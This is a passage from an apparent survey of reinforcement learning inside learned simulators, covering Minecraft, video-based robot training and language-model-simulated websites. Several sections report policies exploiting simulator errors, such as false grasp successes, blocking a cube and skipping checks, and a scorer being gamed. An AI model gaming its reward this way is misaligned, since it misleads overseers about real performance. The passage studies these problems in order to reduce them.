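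Simulator errors could do much more harm in other tasks. Sims and colleagues point out that learned simulators for these tasks are highly accurate, and that in other tasks both problems may occur together. Their experiment shows that an agent can fail after offline training even when its simulator has no errors, so a low score in the real environment does not by itself show that the simulator was at fault.

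### The same recordings, a different agent

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured what an agent loses when it can't collect its own recordings. They trained DreamerV3 on 31 tasks involving simulated movement, robot arms and small arcade games, with three runs of each experiment. One agent learned online in the usual way for a million steps. Two offline agents then learned from its recordings:

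- The passive agent had all of the recordings from the beginning.
- The tandem agent received the same batches of data in the same order as the online agent. It differed only in the random starting values of its networks.

Both offline agents generally did worse than the online agent, and the tandem agent was usually the worse of the two. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first because it had successful recordings from the start, but its score could then become unstable or fall. In the arcade game Space Invaders, it learned faster without losing performance.

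The tandem result is striking because the two agents trained on identical data. Chen and colleagues explain that the agents' different starting values lead to slightly different policies, so the second agent visits places the online agent never recorded, and no new recordings correct the simulator there.

In a maze task, for example, only the online agent reached the goal. The states along its path had a median of 650 visits in the recordings, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. At one point the passive agent's simulator showed it close to the goal when it was somewhere else. Across several tasks, the offline agents' critics also predicted high returns for policies that earned little.

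The researchers then gave the offline agents the online agent's own simulator. The tandem agent used an exact copy at every stage of training, and the passive agent used the final version. Both still scored lower than the online agent, though the tandem agent was only slightly behind in a hopping task. The gap was substantial in a task with a four-legged robot. A simulator that is good enough for one policy can therefore be inadequate for another, as it was when outside policies played in the Pong simulators. Simulator error may not explain the whole loss, because Ostrovski and colleagues found in 2021 that tandem agents do worse even when they learn without a simulator.

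The choice of recordings made a large difference. Training only on the second half of the online agent's recordings, made when it was most skilled, made the passive agent worse, because skilled play covers fewer situations. Recordings from an agent that sought out unfamiliar states improved the passive agent, and passive agents trained on them generally outperformed the agent that had collected them. In difficult tasks, though, too much of this exploration was irrelevant to the task. For the running four-legged robot, a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better than either alone.

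The passive agent also recovered the online agent's performance when it could collect extra data equal to 10% of the original recordings. An adaptive version collected data only when the simulator's error on the agent's current behaviour was more than 1.35 times its error on the recordings. It performed similarly with extra data averaging 5.67% of the recordings. The agent used more real experience than that, because it also played four test episodes every 5,000 steps to measure the error. Collecting new data is practical in a game but impossible for an agent with no access to the real environment.

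### Correcting a simulator with human judgement

*RENEW*, published in July 2026, presents a way to correct a simulator without new recordings. The method uses people's judgements of the simulator's predictions to retrain it. People can often see that a predicted object has passed through a wall, even if they don't know how to perform the task.

1. Disagreement among several networks indicates where the simulator is uncertain.
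2. The simulator generates pairs of short rollouts, mostly starting from uncertain states.
3. A person chooses the more realistic rollout of each pair.
4. Training adjusts the simulator to make the chosen rollout more probable. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the two rollouts, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(ℓ₂−ℓ₁)).
5. The process repeats with updated estimates of uncertainty.

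People comparing rollouts have to be asked about realism rather than success. In a maze, a rollout that passes through a wall may reach the goal sooner, so someone judging success might prefer it and reinforce the error.

In the experiments, a program replaced the human judges and chose the rollout closer to the true outcome. The researchers started with maze simulators that had each been trained on 500 recorded transitions, then used 1,600 comparisons to improve them. The table shows the percentage of transitions the simulators predicted correctly.

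| Maze size | Before | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing uncertain states gave better results at every size, but the advantage was small in the larger mazes. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, 100,000 random comparisons increased the simulator's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Random comparisons probably overwrote some correct predictions.

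Comparisons carry much less information than recordings. Without any recordings, a simulator needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions. The main experiments also measure the simulator's accuracy, not the real return of policies trained in it, so they don't show that the repairs would reduce exploitation.

RENEW is also poorly suited to detecting some kinds of bias. It seldom selects transitions for human feedback when all its networks agree, even if they are all wrong. And a person comparing two rollouts at a pedestrian crossing would find both believable, whether or not the pedestrian steps out, so their choice would not reveal that simulated pedestrians step out only a tenth as often as they should.

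### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 is the strongest evidence that a policy can improve substantially inside a fixed, imperfect simulator. Its task was to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent had to collect wood and stone, make a series of tools and mine iron before it could mine a diamond.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested their agent in 1,000 one-hour games of Minecraft, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game. An imitation agent based on Gemma 3, which was pretrained on much more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. VPT, an older imitation agent that used about 100 times as many hours of recordings, rarely got beyond making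 sticks.

These agents differ in more than their use of a simulator, so the most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after simulated practice. The practice raised the success rate at the milestones tested and made the agent faster. The gain was larger for the harder items. On balance, training in the simulator helped the policy despite any errors that remained in it.

Dreamer 4's simulator had errors. A human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. Earlier Minecraft simulators allowed fewer of these tasks: 5 in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid. After a few blocks were in place, Oasis often added large structures that the player hadn't built. An agent rewarded for building could learn from this that a few blocks are enough. Dreamer 4's simulator did not have this error, but its memory covered only the last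 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed or became unclear.

Several features of the training method probably limited the harm from these errors, although the experiments don't measure their separate effects:

- The training objective penalised the policy for departing from the behaviour it had imitated, and rollouts started from recorded situations.
- The agent learned 20 smaller tasks, and a fixed sequence of prompts guided it from one to the next in the real game. The simulator therefore never had to predict a whole 20-minute game.
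- Half of the training data consisted of recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks. The researchers didn't train the simulator's predictions on that half, to avoid making them too optimistic.
- Policy updates depended on whether a simulated action did better or worse than expected, but not on how much. A wildly exaggerated return therefore had no more influence than a slightly exaggerated one.

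The earlier DreamerV3 agent learned with access to the real game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that every DreamerV3 agent they trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. Comparing the two systems doesn't show how much Dreamer 4 lost by learning offline, because DreamerV3 received information about its inventory and could make tools with a single command, while Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard.

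Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also tested how each design choice affected the simulator. They trained every version for 48 hours, generated 1,024 videos of 20 seconds each, and measured how far these differed statistically from real recordings. The distance fell from 306 for the basic design to 57 for the final one. When the final design used the common training target that they had replaced, the distance was 124. The final design also ran about 27 times as fast as the basic one.

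These tests measure video quality, not the success of policies trained in each version. Also, an imitation policy chose all the actions, so the videos mostly show behaviour like that in the recordings. They reveal less about the unusual actions a policy tries during reinforcement learning.

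## Robot policies trained in generated video

Like Dreamer 4, these robot policies learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts. They usually improve after practising in a video simulator, even though it sometimes shows an action succeeding when it would fail on a real robot. These false successes can harm training more than noisy images do, because the reward usually depends only on whether the task looks complete.

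### How a video generator becomes a training environment

The policies in these studies are vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arm and gripper. They are first trained to imitate human demonstrations, so they often can't recover from mistakes the demonstrators never made. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery, but on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after each attempt.

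In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had the policy practice in a video generator instead of on a physical robot. They modified the generator to take the robot's actions as input, frame by frame, and trained it first on a large collection of robot recordings, then on the policy's own attempts.

1. The policy receives a few real camera frames and chooses its next eight actions.
2. The generator takes the last four frames and the eight actions, and produces the next eight frames.
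3. The policy sees the new frames and chooses eight more actions. This continues, chunk by chunk, until the attempt is over.
4. A second network, the judge, looks at the video in windows of eight frames. If any window looks like a completed task, the attempt earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
5. The training algorithm compares eight attempts from the same starting frames. It makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

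### How a hallucinated grasp earns reward

If the gripper closes beside a cup but the simulated cup rises anyway, the judge gives a reward of 1. A better judge wouldn't fix this error, because the video does show a lifted cup. Zhu and colleagues report that their judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed successes and false alarms, is above 0.95 on every task. That score measures how accurately the judge classifies videos, not whether the videos show what would really happen.

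The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight grasp attempts really succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the simulator also shows one of the failed grasps succeeding, that grasp's advantage changes from −0.58 to 1.29, so training reinforces it. The advantage of each real success falls from 1.73 to 1.29.

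A false success has the most influence when the policy nearly always fails. If all eight attempts fail, WMPO discards the group because there is nothing to compare. If one falsely appears to succeed, WMPO keeps the group and gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

A larger share of apparent successes are also false on hard tasks. If a simulator shows 5% of failures as successes, about 3% of the apparent successes are false for a policy that really succeeds 64% of the time, compared with nearly a quarter for one that really succeeds 14% of the time.

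Random false successes mostly slow learning, but if the same bad grasp succeeds every time in simulation, the policy learns to repeat it. WMPO lacks Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. Zhu and colleagues left it out to save memory and encourage new behaviour, but omitting it also gives the policy more freedom to find the simulator's errors.

### Simulators that have seen failures

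Zhu and colleagues found simulators trained only on successful demonstrations unsuitable because they were biased towards success. *WorldGuide* (2026) also describes this bias. To address it, Zhu and colleagues added the policy's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data.

The test of WMPO used four tasks in Mimicgen, a hand-built simulator that served as the real environment. With 128 recorded attempts per task, WMPO raised the average success rate from 33.6% to 47.1%, while a method that learned from the same recordings without a simulator reached 37.3%. With 1,280 attempts, WMPO reached 57.6% and the other method 42.4%. Training online with the same number of attempts reached only 37.1%, but this is a weak baseline, because a single update at the larger of its two batch sizes uses at least 512 attempts.

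The WMPO policy also learned a way to recover from collisions that was not in the demonstrations. When a square part hit the peg it was supposed to fit over, the policy lifted the part, realigned it and tried again, while the original policy kept pushing. The WMPO policy could learn this only if the simulator showed the collision and the recovery well enough.

In *World-Env*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how leaving failures out of a video simulator's training data affects the policy trained inside it. They used LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten robot tasks each, which runs in a hand-built physics simulator. Their policy started from five demonstrations of each task. They trained one video simulator on successful demonstrations only, and another on those demonstrations plus the policy's own successful and failed attempts. RIPT-VLA, a method that trains policies in LIBERO's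 own physics simulator, serves as a comparison with an exact simulator. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 84.0 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 57.0 |
| Trained in the success-only simulator | 68.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 43.8 |
| Trained in the full simulator | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 57.8 |
| Trained in the exact physics (RIPT-VLA) | 86.2 | 83.4 | 88.6 | 58.4 |
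| Starting policy, no stop signal | 67.4 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 39.8 |

Practice in the success-only simulator appears to have made the policy worse on three of the four suites, but the last row suggests another explanation. A robot can spoil a finished task by continuing to move, so scores fall if nothing tells it to stop. The success-only scores are only 1 to 4 points above those of the starting policy without a stop signal. If Xiao and colleagues tested the success-only policy without a working stop signal, practice didn't harm it. The scores for the full simulator match those from the test with normal stopping, which favours the explanation that practice made the policy worse, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

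The full simulator did about as well as the exact physics, averaging 79.6% compared with 79.2%. The two methods use different rewards, so this comparison only roughly measures the harm from simulator errors, but that harm seems to have been small on this benchmark.

Xiao and colleagues also added random noise to the simulator's images, which lowered success on the Spatial suite only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Leaving out the extra recordings lowered it to 74.4%. The mathematics of noise and bias would predict this difference, although noise in an image is milder than noise in how objects move.

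World-Env's judge estimates the probability that the task is complete and ends the rollout once this exceeds 0.5. At that threshold, 87% of the attempts it classified as successful were successful. The scores at all the thresholds are consistent with a test of 40 videos, of which the judge accepted 15, including 2 false successes. A threshold of 0.2 would have accepted 7 false successes, and one of 0.8 would have rejected 5 of the 14 real successes.

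In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected failures with less human effort by letting a robot play. A model proposes instructions such as "push the object forward", and the robot tries to follow them, running unsupervised for up to eight hours. A simulator trained on six hours of play predicted missed grasps more accurately than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, with an image error of 0.066 compared with 0.080. For successful grasps, the errors were almost equal, at 0.082 and 0.084.

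### WoVR's three remedies

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that a video simulator will always hallucinate and try to limit how much the policy learns from it. They published the paper in February 2026 and later revised it with new results.

The first remedy is to give the simulator the attempt's first real frame, along with the most recent generated frames, each time it generates a chunk. The first frame shows where everything was at the start, which helps stop objects from drifting or vanishing. Without it, the image error over 512 frames rose from 0.091 to 0.133.

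The second remedy starts some rollouts shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the policy often gets wrong. Suppose the grasp comes 150 frames into an attempt and each chunk has eight frames. A rollout from the beginning must generate 18 chunks before the grasp. If each chunk has a 2% chance of a serious error, about 30% of rollouts go wrong before that point. Starting from the real frames just before the grasp avoids those errors. MBPO also starts short rollouts from real states for this reason, but WoVR uses states where the policy tends to fail. The researchers set one starting point for each task, based on when the original policy usually began to fail.

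The third remedy is to retrain the simulator as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues train the simulator on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and let the policy practise in it. They then record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrain the simulator on them and resume practice. During the first stage, simulated success could keep rising while real success lagged behind, but the two agreed better after the retraining.

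The main test used LIBERO, with a starting policy trained to imitate one demonstration of each task. Every method that trained this policy further had 2,500 attempts per suite in the benchmark's physics simulator. Online training learned directly from those attempts, while WMPO and WoVR used them to build their learned simulators. The table gives the revised paper's success rates in per cent.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
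|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Online training | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

The February version gave averages of 39.9% for the starting policy, 44.6% for online training, 46.2% for WMPO and 69.2% for WoVR. WMPO's average rose by almost five points between versions while WoVR's hardly changed, so the size of WoVR's lead depends partly on how its developers ran WMPO. WoVR's lead is large in both versions, but it shrinks when the starting policy is already good. With all the demonstrations, the starting policy averaged 88.1%, WMPO 92.4% and WoVR 96.0%.

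### What the comparison isolates

WoVR differs from WMPO in its larger video generator, different judge, critical-moment starts and refreshed simulator. Jiang and colleagues tested some of these differences separately on two suites.

| WoVR variant | Attempts used to train the simulator | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refreshed | 1,500 by the original policy | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Never refreshed | 2,500 by the original policy | 77.8 | 77.2 |
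| No critical-moment starts | 1,500 original, 1,000 improved | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Full method | 1,500 original, 1,000 improved | 84.2 | 80.8 |

The February paper reported 81.5% on one suite for the full method, 78.2% without critical-moment starts and 71.0% with a simulator that was never refreshed. The 10.5-point gap between the first and last results could come from using data from the improved policy or from using more data overall. The revised paper separates these explanations by comparing equal amounts of data from the original and improved policies. Data from the improved policy gave results 6.4 points higher on Spatial and 3.6 points higher on Object. This is good evidence that a simulator becomes less useful as the policy moves away from the simulator's training data.

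The evidence for critical-moment starts is weaker. They added 2.6 and 3.0 points, but differences of that size can easily arise by chance at these success rates, because LIBERO has 50 test episodes per task, or 500 per suite.

Even WoVR's unrefreshed simulator with 2,500 attempts trained policies that scored 10 points higher than WMPO's on Spatial and nearly 12 points higher on Object. The generator, the judge and the critical-moment starts could all have contributed. Image quality alone may not explain the gap. Over 512 frames, WoVR's simulator had an image error of 0.091, compared with 0.105 for the type of generator used in WMPO, but the two were nearly equal on a measure that accounts for motion, at 0.154 and 0.156.

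On the long tasks, WMPO scored the same as its starting policy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a less reliable simulator can't support long tasks. But WMPO's simulator didn't make the policy worse, and a policy can fail to improve for reasons other than simulator error. Online training, which had no simulator errors, gained only 0.8 points on the same tasks. In the World-Env comparison, practice in the exact physics gained only 1.4 points on the long suite. When success is rare, most groups of attempts contain little to learn from. WoVR gained 22 points, so the policy could have learned more from 2,500 attempts, but no test on the long suite shows which of WoVR's changes made the difference.

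Another possible remedy is to penalize rollouts that seem unreliable, much as MOPO penalizes uncertain predictions. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to estimate how unreliable each rollout is and reduces the rollout's reward accordingly. The paper reports better results than its baselines on LIBERO. The network learns from hand-chosen signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss a false success that looks normal.

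### Results on physical robots

WoVR's February version reported that success on a real robot rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, with 30 trials per task. If these figures came from only 30 trials before and 30 after, the gain would still be unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points.

The revised paper covers six tasks on two robot arms, again with 30 trials per task. On a Franka Panda arm, the starting policy succeeded in 46 of 90 trials, WMPO in 58 and WoVR in 72. WoVR's gain over the starting policy is clear, at roughly 16 to 42 percentage points. Its lead over WMPO is less certain, at roughly 3 to 28 points. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker still. WoVR opened a drawer in 19 of 30 trials and the starting policy in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

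The second arm, an AgileX Piper, reports its own position less accurately. On this arm, the starting policy succeeded in 14 of 90 trials, the policy trained with WMPO in 17, and the policy trained with WoVR in 26. The WoVR policy therefore still failed more than two-thirds of the time. A stronger starting policy, π0.5, improved its success rate on the same tasks from 34.4% to 56.7% after training in the simulator.

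These trials measure how reliably the finished policies perform, not how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. They also don't test the third remedy, because Jiang and colleagues achieved the gains without refreshing the simulator with new data from physical robots. To cover more behaviour from the start, they recorded attempts by copies of the policy saved at different stages of imitation training.

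The earlier studies had less evidence from real robots. Zhu and colleagues tested WMPO on one task, fitting a part onto a peg with 5 millimetres of clearance. Success rose from 16 of 30 trials (53%) to 21 of 30 (70%), which could be chance. In one of their examples, the simulator predicted the attempt correctly until the last moment but missed the part getting stuck. They say such errors were rare. World-Env's policy improved on all four real-robot tasks, and its average success rate rose from 25% to 42.5%. Each task's scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task.

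### Policies that exploited the simulator

Reports of real harm are less common than reports of improvement. The clearest comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that policies in several of their comparison training runs exploited the simulator's false predictions, so success appeared to rise in the simulator while real-world success was lower. Training in the simulator built from play data raised real-world success by up to 65% over the original policy, which suggests that the same kind of training can help or harm depending on the simulator's own training data.

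In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the policy learned during its first round of practice to exploit the simulator by moving in front of a cube. Adding real rollouts from that policy to the simulator's training data corrected the problem. The paper identifies near-successes as especially hard to simulate, because a small error in the robot's movement decides the outcome. For example, a grasp that misses by a few millimetres looks almost the same as one that holds.

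Exploitation is also possible without reinforcement learning. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a video simulator with one trained to imitate real demonstrations and attempts from the same simulator that a judge had called successful. Reinforcement learning did better on a real robot, despite visible flaws in the video. The paper suggests that imitation is more vulnerable to hallucinations and to mistakes by the judge. It reports an 18-fold improvement over the original policy on one task, placing an eggplant in a sink, which is possible only if the original policy succeeded less than 6% of the time.

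Published studies probably understate how often training fails. Most introduce a new method, and the method's developers choose the tasks, tune the settings and stop training when the policy is good. If a run makes the policy worse, they are more likely to report it as a baseline, as Yin and colleagues did, or leave it out.

### Tests by other teams

No team appears to have repeated WoVR's experiments in full, but others have tested parts of these methods. *WorldArena 2.0* trained policies with GRPO in seven learned simulators, including WoVR's, keeping each simulator fixed. When tested in the benchmark's physics, all the resulting policies beat the starting policy, but none matched a policy trained in that physics. The shortfall is evidence that errors in the learned simulators limited the final policies, even though training in them helped. In a small real-robot test, average progress through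 the task was 10% for the starting policy, 25% after training in WoVR's simulator and 30% after training in another simulator, Ctrl-World.

WMPO has more independent support. Besides Jiang and colleagues' tests, *WorldSample* (2026) compared WMPO with HIL-SERL, which learns on the physical robot with human help. WMPO succeeded more often on all five tasks, averaging 69% to HIL-SERL's 56%. WorldSample's own method, which adds simulated experience to real practice, averaged 82%. Both teams were promoting competing methods, so they had little reason to exaggerate WMPO's results.

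*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up to WoVR, checked whether simulated success predicts real success. It tested two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts per policy and task in the simulator and another 120 on the robot. The correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only six points and would be just as high if the simulator overstated every success rate by the same amount. Another experiment in the paper hints at such a bias. In the simulator, 480 of 512 attempts (94%) passed the filter for success, compared with 401 of what appear to have been about 500 attempts (80%) on the robot. Training the policy to imitate the simulated successes still raised its success rate from 71% to 91% when the objects always started in the same places, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% when their positions varied.

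## Language agents trained in simulated text and software environments

A language model can serve as the learned simulator for agents that shop on websites, call software tools or play text games. On some tasks, agents trained this way have performed nearly as well as agents trained in the real environment. In a direct comparison, agents trained in environments written as program code did better than agents trained in a language-model simulator, but much of that advantage may have come from the code environments' more reliable rewards.

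### How a language model acts as the environment

A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the same training works on records of an agent's interactions, which alternate between actions and the environment's responses. The trained model predicts the environment's response when the record ends with an action, and the agent's next action when it ends with a response.

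During a rollout, the simulator receives the task, the history and the latest action, such as a click on "add to basket", and writes the page that should follow. The agent reads the page and chooses its next action. At the end, the simulator or a separate judge decides whether the task is complete, and the reward is usually 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Because there is no real shop behind these pages, the only record of the basket is the text of earlier pages and actions, and the simulator has to infer the basket's contents again for every new page.

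A program with a database would track the basket reliably, but someone has to be able to write the program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a trade-off in which language-model simulators are less predictable but can cover services that are impractical to program, such as search engines.

### An item that comes back

Suppose a basket holds headphones and a cable, and the task is to remove the headphones and buy only the cable.

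1. The agent deletes the headphones, and the simulator returns a message confirming it.
2. The agent opens the delivery options, which add a long page to the history.
3. The agent goes back to check the basket. The simulator writes a page that lists the headphones again, because baskets in its training data usually keep their contents from one page to the next.
4. The agent deletes the headphones again, but they keep reappearing until it runs out of steps. The reward is 0.

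In another attempt, the agent deletes the headphones and goes straight to the checkout. The judge receives the confirmation message and gives a reward of 1.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, checks the basket in four of them, and the headphones reappear in two of those four. Those two attempts fail and the other six succeed. Under GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the robot studies, the average advantage is −0.58 for the attempts with a check and 0.58 for those without, so the agent learns to skip the check. In a real shop, where a deletion occasionally fails, it would sometimes buy headphones that the customer didn't want. More practice wouldn't correct this, because although the headphones reappear at random, the error only penalises checking and so biases the comparison between the two behaviours.

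### How well simulated rollouts carry over

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether language-model simulators stay consistent over whole tasks. They recorded GPT-4o's attempts, including failures, at household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They then trained small language models to predict the environment's response to each action.

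Like Huang and colleagues, they tested each simulator by replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. All columns except the ratio are percentages.

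| Environment | Responses predicted exactly | Success in real environment | Success in simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

If every inexact response ruined a rollout, only about 10% of ten-step rollouts in WebShop would carry over, so most mismatches were probably harmless. The harmful ones came mainly from search results, which the simulator can't reproduce without the shop's catalogue. When Li and colleagues started rollouts from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

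The paper concludes that a simulator's benefits depend on how complex the environment is and how much of the agents' behaviour the recordings cover. The evidence on complexity is fairly clear. Accuracy in the first three environments levelled off at about 20,000 recordings, while in WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000. In StableToolBench, a collection of single calls to online tools, it was still improving at 160,000.

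The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In SciWorld, the researchers compared a simulator trained on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents. They tested both with four other agents that appeared in neither training set. For one of these, the weak agent GPT-4o-mini, the broader recordings raised the consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. But across all four, the average success rate of replayed actions barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Their average success rate inside the simulator rose from 25.9% to 43.5%, compared with 37.2% in the real environment, so the broader recordings made the simulator somewhat too easy for these agents instead of too hard.

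Li and colleagues also found several ways simulators help agents. In SciWorld, an agent that imitated 1,000 successful simulated attempts did as well as one that imitated 1,000 real ones. In WebShop, agents could preview a purchase in the simulator before making it. With up to four previews, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34%. None of these tests used reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts, which could teach an agent to exploit the simulator's errors.

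### Rewarding agreement with the real next state

In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to predict the environment's responses before it learned to act. This raised its final success rate in ALFWorld and SciWorld. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) develops the same idea, but rewards predictions for having the right meaning rather than the exact words.

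The agent acts in the real environment, and the researchers save the environment's responses. The agent then practises predicting those responses. A separate model converts each predicted text and the real one into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, the agent can learn to complete tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning in the real environment.

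The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, a test in which the agent handles customer-service requests.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting exact words | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Predicting meaning | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Exact words, then tasks | 80.4 | 40.3 |
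| Meaning, then tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict meaning helped even before the agent received any reward for completing tasks. In τ²-bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. A control agent that had the same data but earned rewards only for correctly formatted answers reached only 15.1% in ALFWorld, so the gain came from learning to predict.

Results also depended on how agreement was measured. When a language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1, it sometimes rewarded answers that exploited the scoring, and the success rate in ALFWorld fell to 3.6%.

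This method trains the agent itself to predict outcomes instead of building a separate simulator. The agent never practises on its own predictions, so a wrong prediction can't give it a false reward for an action. The results therefore show that comparing predictions with real outcomes can improve an agent, but they don't show how well the agent would learn inside a simulator trained the same way.

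### Reinforcement learning on simulated experience

DreamGym, introduced in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), trains agents by reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts. Its simulator is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to explain what an action would do and then write the next state and reward. The simulated web pages are simplified lists of elements without the underlying code. For each prediction, the simulator receives the task, the history of the attempt and similar past experiences. It also creates new tasks by varying those the agent completes only some of the time.

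The success rates in the table are averages over three agent models and, in the reinforcement-learning rows, also over two algorithms. WebArena consists of working copies of websites such as shops and forums.

| Training | Real steps during agent training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
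| DreamGym | 0 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

On WebShop, agents trained in DreamGym did about as well as agents trained in the real environment. On ALFWorld they scored lower in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average, although Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym as matching real training on both benchmarks. A short period of real training afterwards closed the gap. The combination beat longer training in the real environment in nine of the 12 comparisons on the two benchmarks, so simulated experience can be a good start even when it isn't a full substitute.

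The count of zero real steps excludes the recordings used to train the simulator, which ranged from 3,600 attempts for WebShop to 5,200 for ALFWorld. At about ten steps per attempt, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps. DreamGym therefore saves less real experience than the table suggests, although developers can reuse the recordings for many agents.

Simulated experience had its largest advantage on WebArena, partly because training in the real environment worked badly. The researchers could run only four copies at once and had to reset them by hand. Some attempts failed to run properly, and WebArena's own checker misjudged some tasks, so real software can also give false rewards. Even with DreamGym, no agent completed more than 14.5% of the tasks.

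Removing parts of DreamGym gives some evidence that a worse simulator trains a worse agent. When the written reasoning was removed, GPT-4o rated the simulator's output as less informative and more prone to hallucination, and the trained agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena. Removing the history made the simulated episodes much less consistent, but the paper doesn't report how this affected the trained agent.

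The task generator could also favour the wrong tasks. It selects for a mixture of successes and failures, which normally indicates suitable difficulty. But inconsistent responses from the simulator, such as the reappearing headphones, could produce the same mixture.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves in the real environment. The bound equals the estimated gain in the simulator, minus a penalty for changing the policy and a penalty for simulator error. The second penalty comes from applying a looser form of the simulation lemma to both the old and new policies. This penalty is 3.6 with rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9, exact reward predictions and a transition error of 0.01. An attempt in these tasks can earn at most 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

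They use the bound to argue that a simulator needs correct rewards and plausible transitions but doesn't have to copy the environment closely. However, the bound counts a harmless change of wording as heavily as a missing product, so value equivalence supports their argument better.

### Replacing predictions with code and databases

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the code for environments instead of simulating them. GPT-5 invents a scenario, such as a shop, and a set of user tasks, then writes a database, the tools that read and change it, and code to check each task. If a program fails to run, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again. They generated 1,000 environments, with an average of 35 tools each. Deleting headphones from the basket changes the database, and every later view of the basket reads that database, so the headphones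 can't reappear unless the program has a bug.

In a sample of 100 environments, one language model found bugs in 74% and another found them in 83%. By their estimates, the bugs made 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible, respectively. Such a bug biases training, because a tool that fails every time teaches the agent to avoid a method that would work in real software. But a developer can reproduce the bug, which makes it easier to find and fix than a simulator's contradictions.

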